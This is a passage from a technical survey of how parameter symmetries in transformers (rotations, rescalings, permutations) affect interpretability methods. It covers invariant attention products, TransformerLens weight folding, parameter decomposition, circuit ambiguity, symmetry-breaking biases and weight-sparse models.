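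If an invertible matrix A transforms the activations, replacing a linear probe w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw keeps its predictions the same. This extends the earlier rule for rotations. Training a new probe instead may give different predictions, because many training methods penalise the squared length of w, and stretching a coordinate lets the probe use it with a smaller weight and therefore a smaller penalty. A rotation leaves this penalty unchanged, but it can change a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of w's entries.

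Similarly, rotating an autoencoder's encoder and decoder along with the residual stream preserves every feature's activity. Retraining the autoencoder instead makes the control essential, because even two autoencoders trained on the same activations differ. An autoencoder trained on an attention head's value vectors may also learn different features, because equivalent weights can stretch those vectors and so change how much each direction counts in the reconstruction error.

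Very little about a query matrix on its own is invariant. Without RoPE, we can replace W_Q with AW_Q for any invertible A, as long as we adjust W_K to compensate. If W_Q has full rank, some A makes all its singular values equal to 1. The only property of W_Q alone that all these changes preserve is its null space, the set of residual stream vectors it maps to zero.

### The combined attention matrices

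Elhage and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a head's four matrices as two products:

W_QK = W_QᵀW_K
W_OV = W_OW_V

The product W_QK determines which tokens the head attends to, and W_OV determines what it writes when it attends to them. Changes of basis inside the head cancel in both products. For example, W_Q = [2 0; 0 1] with W_K = [1 0; 0 1] gives the same W_QK as W_Q = [1 0; 0 1] with W_K = [2 0; 0 1]. The singular values of W_Q are 2 and 1 in the first case and 1 and 1 in the second, but those of W_QK are 2 and 1 in both.

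Rotating the residual stream by U turns W_QK into U·W_QK·Uᵀ and does the same to W_OV. This changes the entries but not the singular values or eigenvalues. The singular values of W_QK measure how strongly the attention score responds to pairs of directions, one in the query token's vector and one in the key token's. In GPT-2 small, both matrices are 768 × 768 but have at most 64 nonzero singular values, because each head has 64 dimensions.

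Multiplying by the embedding and unembedding as well gives tables that don't depend on the residual stream's coordinates. For example, W_U·W_OV·W_E, where W_E is the embedding and W_U the unembedding, shows how attending to each token changes the score of every next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this table has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised it by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score, which suggests that the head copies. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. Elhage and colleagues consider this strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own scores.

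They also measured how strongly a later head's keys read an earlier head's output, by dividing the norm of W_QK·W_OV by the product of the norms of W_QK and W_OV. This score is also the same for all equivalent weights, because the rotations cancel.

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to MLPs. They use transcoders, which imitate an MLP block with a large set of rarely active features. They measure the connection between two features by the inner product of the direction the earlier one writes and the direction the later one reads. Rotating the residual stream preserves this inner product. Many connections are noise, so they keep only unusually strong ones, then run the model to check that the tokens these connections suggest activate the feature.

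Some measurements should differ between equivalent weights. In *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) trained a network to predict from weights alone how similar two layers' activations are. They gave it the combined attention matrices and made it insensitive to the order of neurons. They did not remove every symmetry, because some rescalings preserve a model's output but change the similarity the network must predict.

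### Predicting induction heads from an invariant

With RoPE, the combined query–key matrix depends on the distance Δ between two tokens, because the rotation R_Δ stands between W_Q and W_K. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much this matrix varies:

ρ = average over Δ of |W_Qᵀ(R_Δ − I)W_K|² / |W_QᵀW_K|²

Here |·|² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and Δ takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the model's maximum text length. If ρ is zero, the head's scores do not vary with distance across these values. The query–key symmetries that RoPE allows and rotations of the stream both leave ρ unchanged.

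In a head with one pair of coordinates and W_Q = W_K = I, a turn through θ contributes 2 − 2cos θ, which is 2 for a quarter turn but about 0.0001 for a turn of 0.01 radians. A head that relies on slowly turning pairs can therefore have a low ρ.

Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head behaved as an induction head on repeated sequences of random tokens. The correlations are between ranks.

| Model | Correlation | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall |
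|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

This makes sense, because an induction head attends to matching content wherever it occurs. Bento describes ρ as a measure of capacity, since a head with a high ρ may still ignore position on a given input. Other heads also have low ρ, so a low value does not identify an induction head. The experiment covers only induction heads, although the title mentions head specialisation in general.

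ρ is also not fully invariant, because adding the same number to all of a query's scores can change ρ without changing the attention weights. Bento argues that weight decay discourages such additions.

To test a possible application, Bento used YaRN, a method for adapting RoPE to longer texts, on only the half of Mistral-7B's heads with the highest ρ. Perplexity on short texts rose from 7.63 to 12.92, compared with 19.37 when YaRN changed every head. On longer texts it rose from 5.44 to 130.34, compared with 162.96. The original model already handled both lengths well, so the tests show that changing half the heads did less damage than changing all of them, but not that it successfully extended the model to longer texts.

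### How TransformerLens rewrites weights

The combined matrices W_QK and W_OV are invariant only if we also account for the normalisation layer's learned scales. If we double one of these scales and halve the matching column of W_Q, W_K and W_V, the output stays the same, but the entries of both combined matrices change.

The documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* explains how this software library removes such freedom before analysis. By default, it makes four changes:

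- It multiplies each normalisation layer's learned scales into the matrices that follow, a step called folding, and moves the layer's biases into the biases that follow.
- It subtracts the mean from everything that writes to the residual stream, unless the model uses RMSNorm.
- It centres the unembedding, so that the scores it produces average zero across the vocabulary.
- It moves the heads' redundant value biases into the layer's output bias.

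These changes put the weights in a partial canonical form, and the choice of form can affect an analysis. Suppose a head adds 5, 4 and 3 to the scores of the only three tokens in a vocabulary. After centring, it adds 1, 0 and −1. The probabilities are the same, but the head no longer seems to promote the second token. The difference between the first and third tokens is 2 in both versions, so a measurement based on score differences passes the test even without centring. Centring also keeps the eigenvalues that Elhage and colleagues used to detect copying from changing when we add the same vector to every token's row of the unembedding.

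An experimental option, off by default, also chooses coordinates inside each head. It uses the singular value decomposition W_QK = USVᵀ, where S is diagonal and the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors. The new matrices are

W_Q = √S·Uᵀ
W_K = √S·Vᵀ

so W_QW_Qᵀ and W_KW_Kᵀ both equal S. The pair is therefore balanced. For the other pair, TransformerLens makes a different choice. It puts all the singular values into W_V, so that W_O preserves lengths and the size of a head's internal vector equals the size of what it writes.

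If the singular values are all different, this fixes the head's coordinates except for their signs. If two are equal, the corresponding coordinates can still rotate. The query–key step does not work with RoPE, because the new coordinates generally mix coordinate pairs that RoPE rotates at different speeds. None of these steps fixes the order of the MLP neurons or the rotation of the residual stream.

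### Parameter decomposition

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for a network's parts directly in its weights, which they write as a sum of components. The components must add up to the network's actual weights, the network should need only a few of them for any one input, and each should be simple, with low-rank matrices. They note that the first requirement is stricter than reproducing the network's behaviour. The decomposition therefore describes one point on the orbit.

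A decomposition of one set of weights can still carry over to equivalent weights. If W_Q = P₁ + P₂, then AW_Q = AP₁ + AP₂, and the pieces keep their ranks. If we convert the pieces of W_K to match, switching off a piece has the same effect on the output as before. But rerunning the method on the new weights might give different pieces, because the method measures a piece's simplicity by its singular values, which A can change.

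*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that depends less on the coordinates. It divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Four of the five terms in the training objective depend only on the model's outputs, how many pieces the model needs and how often it needs them, so their values stay the same when the decomposition is converted to equivalent weights. The fifth term penalises any difference between the original matrix and the sum of its pieces, and stretching the coordinates can change this penalty.

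In a language model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position. The method splits W_Q and W_K separately, but the analysis then combines their pieces. Each query piece produces a vector u and each key piece a vector k, and their contribution to the attention score at distance Δ depends on uᵀR_Δk. This product is the same for all equivalent weights, although u and k separately are not. One pair of pieces interacted strongly at short distances in several heads. Removing its query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect.

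The paper also compares the size of each piece across heads, but treats this as only weak evidence that a computation spans several heads. This caution is justified because rescaling a head's query and key weights changes the size of a query piece in that head but not the piece's effect.

### Passing the test does not make an explanation unique

Several incompatible explanations of the same weights can all pass the tests used to check them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows this in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR and small enough to search exhaustively. The paper tests each candidate circuit by removing every neuron and connection outside it and checking whether the remainder still computes XOR perfectly. 85 circuits passed. The paper then looks for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with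 its activations. There were 535.8 such readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all.

Starting from an algorithm did not help. The experiment used two algorithms that compute XOR from simpler gates. It altered activations to search for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Symmetries do not cause this ambiguity, since the weights were fixed. Reordering the neurons would change the indices of the neurons in each circuit but not the number of circuits. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. It is unclear how common such ambiguity is in language models, where nobody can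 list every circuit.

A stricter criterion could exclude some of these explanations. A circuit may work when everything else is absent but fail when part of the rest is present. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that removing any combination of unneeded pieces preserve the output. Their decomposition only partly meets this requirement. When they searched for the most damaging combination, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.22 after 320. The criterion also doesn't guarantee that only one explanation remains.

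Some explanations may differ only in how they describe the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They turn this into a score for whether two models, A and B, share an interpretation, without having to say what it is:

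1. Create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit for the task.
2. Check whether two variants of A have more similar activations than a variant of A and a variant of B do, and do the same starting from B.
3. Repeat many times. The score is 0 if variants of the same model are always more similar, and 1 if this happens half the time.

Some similarity measures are based on how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into another's, so rotating or stretching all the activations does not by itself make two models look different.

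Sun and Toneva tested the score on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 transformer versions of each. Versions of the same program scored high. Different programs that sort the list averaged 0.43 with one another, but 0.01 with programs that count. On the task of identifying an indirect object, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

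The score still depends on a circuit that someone has already found. If that circuit omits an important component, altering the component may produce a variant that works differently from the original. When both models allow several interpretations, a high score also doesn't establish which one is right.

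## Can the redundancy be removed so that individual weights can be interpreted?

A single entry of a query matrix can take almost any value without changing what the network computes, as long as other weights change to compensate, so interpreting individual weights requires reducing this redundancy. Researchers have tried standardising the weights after training, changing the architecture so that fewer settings are equivalent, and training networks in which most weights are zero. So far, only the sparse networks have produced many individual weights that people can interpret, and they need far more computation than ordinary networks of similar ability.

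### Balancing each neuron

A canonical form is one representative chosen from each orbit by a fixed rule. For ReLU neurons, a natural rule is to rescale the weights so that the incoming norm p equals the outgoing norm q. For example, norms of 8 and 2 become 4 and 4. The same kind of rescaling equalises an attention head's query and key norms.

Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, instead encourages balance during training by adding a penalty to the loss:

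λ · (average over neurons of (log p − log q)²)

The penalty depends only on the ratio of the two norms and is zero when they are equal. Terin describes it as acting only on the redundant directions, but its gradient can also change the function. In the smallest network, the penalty's gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, so following it keeps w₁² + w₂² constant. From (2, 0.5), the penalty alone would lead to about (1.46, 1.46) and change the function from x to 2.125x, which the task loss would have to correct. Rescaling the weights once, after training, avoids this problem.

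Terin tested the penalty on a network with 20 hidden ReLU neurons, trained by gradient descent to fit a noisy, wave-shaped curve. With λ = 0.05, the validation error was 0.516, almost the same as without the penalty (0.517). With λ = 0.5, it rose to 0.63. At a high learning rate, the penalty with λ = 0.2 stabilized training but raised the error from 0.521 to 0.568. The experiment did not test whether balanced weights are easier to interpret.

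Balancing removes only the rescaling symmetry. The 20 neurons can still appear in any of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and a balanced attention head's internal coordinates can still be rotated. Other rules remove more of the redundancy. The optional singular value decomposition in TransformerLens also fixes most of a head's rotations, and choosing the weights with the smallest total norm can remove unnecessary neurons.

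A canonical form makes weights easier to compare, but it does not make them individually interpretable. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things still responds to all of them after its weights are balanced.

### Breaking the rotations in attention

Rotations give no conserved quantity under gradient flow, which has no inertia. Some optimizers do have inertia, and Noether's theorem then applies to them in its usual form. One is Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which moves the weights like a particle without friction. The particle's mass grows as the loss falls, so it slows down near good solutions. If the loss does not change when two weights x and y rotate, ECD conserves their angular momentum

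m · (x · dy/dt − y · dx/dt)

where m is the mass.

In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) argue that this hinders ECD in transformers. Each of the 580,608 independent rotations in GPT-2 small's attention heads has its own angular momentum. ECD's total energy is fixed, so energy used to rotate a head is not available for reducing the loss. Training starts with no angular momentum, but the small random turns that ECD uses to explore can add some.

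To break the symmetry, they add a bias b to every query and another bias to every value. Training does not adjust these biases. If R rotates the queries and keys but leaves b fixed, the score changes from (q + b)·k to

(Rq + b)·(Rk) = q·k + b·(Rk)

which is generally different, because b·(Rk) need not equal b·k. A single fixed b would still allow rotations that leave b in place, so they draw new random biases for every batch. After training, the model uses the average biases. The average query bias is 0.5 in every coordinate.

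Using the averages of the random biases in the finished model restores most of the freedom to rotate queries and keys. With 64 coordinates per head, a fixed query bias removes only 63 of the 2,016 independent query–key rotations. The random biases can still affect which of the equivalent sets of weights training reaches.

Silverstein and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 500 million tokens. The table shows the lowest validation loss from two runs of each kind.

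| Optimizer | Standard attention | Random biases |
|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| SGD with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |

The three optimizers that improved respect rotations at least approximately, while AdamW, which got worse, does not. This fits the theory, but these models used PReLU, a version of ReLU with a trainable slope for negative inputs. With GELU, the usual activation for GPT-2, ECD reached a loss of 3.17 without the biases, and adding them lowered the loss by only 0.03 on average. The attention heads have the same rotations with either activation, so the rotations alone cannot explain ECD's poor results with PReLU.

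The biases also offer a way to interpret attention. The query bias adds b·k to a token's score whatever the query is, so a head can favour certain tokens by giving them keys that point in the direction of b. For each of the 144 heads, the team compared b with the key of every token in the vocabulary and listed the 15 most and 15 least aligned tokens. In ECD models with the biases, the most aligned tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.73 with b. In models without them, the average was 0.49, about what random directions would give.

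In one first-layer head, the most aligned tokens included "Considering", "Given" and "Nonetheless", and the least aligned were word fragments such as "oll" and "rim". All 12 ECD models favoured words that often start sentences, and 11 suppressed noise such as encoding errors. Several of these models shared a random seed, so the 12 results are not independent. The analysis computed keys from the token embeddings alone, which is less accurate for later layers because the residual stream there contains much more than the embedding.

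A similar analysis is possible without breaking the symmetry. In a model with trained query biases, such as GPT-2, changing the coordinates inside a head changes both the query bias b and the key k but leaves their dot product b·k the same. The fixed bias gives each head one direction that researchers know in advance and that has a clear role, but it does not make the head's individual weights interpretable.

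### Using only invariant quantities

In *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, François and Ravera (2026) object that added biases introduce arbitrary directions that may obscure what a model has learned. They propose building transformers from quantities that the symmetries leave unchanged. For example, a model could learn the products W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V directly instead of four separate matrices.

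The difficulty is that these products must have low rank. In GPT-2 small, a head's query and key matrices together have 98,304 weights, while their product has 589,824 entries and a rank of at most 64. Keeping only the 64 largest singular values after every training step could enforce this limit, but it takes extra computation. Writing the product as two smaller matrices would take less computation but would bring back the original redundancy.

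They also propose keeping the usual matrices and removing the part of each update that moves along the orbit. This would not affect training with plain gradient descent, whose updates have no such part, but it could affect training with Adam or momentum.

François and Ravera report no experiments. Even if training on the products works well, the individual entries of those products would still depend on the coordinates chosen for the residual stream, which can be rotated.

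### A symmetry can survive on the data

Removing permutation symmetry requires a different approach, such as a W-asymmetric network, which fixes some of each neuron's incoming weights at random values and trains the rest. The fixed connections differ from neuron to neuron, so swapping two neurons is no longer an exact symmetry. Bürgin and colleagues show that the neurons may still be interchangeable on the inputs the network actually receives.

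They call neurons identifiable if independent training runs consistently assign the same features to the same neurons. To predict when this happens, they define a feature's realisation cost for a neuron as the smallest norm of trainable weights that lets the neuron compute the feature on the network's inputs. Weight decay favours assignments with a low total realisation cost.

In their example, every input has the form

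(a, εa, b, εb)

where a and b vary and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Neuron 1 receives only the first and fourth entries, and neuron 2 receives only the second and third. The other connections are fixed at zero. Suppose the network needs one neuron to compute ReLU(a) and the other to compute ReLU(b). Neuron 1 can read a from the first entry with a weight of 1, but it can read b only from the fourth entry, which takes a weight of 1/ε. For neuron 2, the costs are reversed.

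| ε | Total squared weights if neuron 1 computes ReLU(a) | Total if neuron 1 computes ReLU(b) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 200 |
| 0 | 2 | impossible |

The connections are the same in every row and always prevent an exact swap of the two neurons. But when ε = 1, both neurons can compute either feature equally well, so nothing favours one assignment over the other. Images may often be closer to this case, because a neuron with no connection to one pixel can usually estimate that pixel's value from neighbouring pixels.

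Experiments by Bürgin and colleagues support this explanation. They trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, then averaged the weights of pairs of separately trained networks. When the fixed connections were all zero, averaging worked badly unless they first aligned the neurons, as with ordinary networks. When the fixed connections had large random values, averaging worked without alignment for the digit networks and partly for the photograph networks. With these values, a neuron's best match in the other network was usually the neuron with the same index.

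Large fixed values were not always enough. In a test with 64 neurons and artificial data, the team varied the number of independent directions in the inputs. Averaging two networks lowered accuracy by 6.1 percentage points with 32 directions and by 46.4 points with two. In two dimensions, some of the 64 neurons' fixed weights must have nearly the same effect on the data, so those neurons can exchange roles with little change to the network's output.

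If neurons were identifiable, we could reasonably compare neuron 217 across training runs. But the fixed weights must be large compared with the trained ones, which limits what the neurons can learn. The team proves that a two-layer ReLU network of this kind cannot approximate some functions well if its trained weights stay small. The large, random fixed weights also make it harder to tell from a neuron's weights what it has learned.

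### Training most weights to zero

Sparsity also removes rotational symmetry, because rotating a sparse matrix usually fills in its zeros. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns [1 0; 0 1] into [0.71 −0.71; 0.71 0.71], which has four nonzero entries instead of two. A limit on the number of nonzero weights therefore distinguishes the coordinate axes from other bases. Reordering and rescaling preserve the number of zeros, so those symmetries remain wherever the architecture allows them.

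In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each AdamW step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The search removed neurons and other single channels by fixing them at their average activations. The sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit from the sparse model also badly damaged the model's performance on the corresponding task.

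The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections:

1. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.
3. The sign of the copied signal determines which mark the model predicts.

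Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. The full sparse model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

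The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser improves interpretability but worsens its predictions. The team thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense models, and had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

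### Can people interpret single weights in these models?

A small circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for a short description of when each weight matters across all of a model's text. They tested a sample of the nonzero MLP weights as follows:

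1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show these passages to a language model, which proposes 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters.
3. Restore the weight only where a rule applies, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. Then restore it only where the rule does not apply.
4. Accept the best rule if the first restoration recovers at least 75% of the loss and the second at most 25%. The rule may apply to no more than half the tokens.
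5. Test the rule again on ten new samples of text.

For one weight in the OpenAI model, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight only at those tokens recovered all the lost performance.

The table shows the share of weights with an acceptable rule. The last column counts only weights whose rules worked reliably on the new samples. The two story models come from the researcher Drori.

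| Model | Same text used to write the rule | New text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models provide the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training text. Python has many fixed keywords, which may make simple rules for the OpenAI model easier to find. The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules, though the four models ranked in the same order with all four rule-writing models the team tried.

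Parameter symmetry may be one reason for the low rates in dense models, since rotating the residual stream mixes each neuron's input weights. Superposition could also lower the rates, and the study does not separate the two causes.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. The rules also refer only to nearby tokens, so the method would miss a weight whose importance depends on the meaning of a whole sentence. Even in the best case, about 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule.

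### Does this help with existing dense models?

Balancing can standardise the weights of an existing model without changing its function. The added biases, fixed connections and sparse training all require training a new model, but two groups have tried to use sparsity to explain a dense model.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense model, with small networks called bridges translating between their activations at every layer. In a four-layer model, they found the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark, changed its value and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon. These results suggest that a sparse model can help locate information in a dense one, but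 they do not show that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) works directly on the dense model's weights. It approximates a weight matrix W by a product AB of two matrices with many zeros. Each coordinate between A and B becomes a unit that connects a few inputs to a few outputs. Any invertible change of basis between A and B leaves their product unchanged, but most would destroy the zeros.

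They first replaced one MLP matrix at a time, in models including the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-27B. Their replacements matched the accuracy of other replacement methods with less than 1% as much data, and gave circuits with fewer connections. In GPT-2 small, exact factorisations without zeros gave larger circuits, so the advantage comes from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix in two.

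The team then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. The small errors in each matrix accumulated, giving a loss of 3.90, which further training of the nonzero entries reduced to 3.44. A model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but needed 2.9 billion tokens, compared with about 21 million for the factorisation and further training.

This makes Yan and colleagues' method the most practical option so far for an existing dense model, but it has two limitations. First, the sparse version only approximates the original, and the further training moves its weights away from the original factorisation, so an explanation of it may not fully apply to the dense model. Second, the method reduces the freedom inside each factorised matrix but keeps the model's existing residual stream coordinates. If the stream is rotated, a unit that wrote to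 a few coordinates will usually write to many, and a new factorisation may find different units. Applying the method to a rotated copy of the same model would show how much the units depend on those coordinates.
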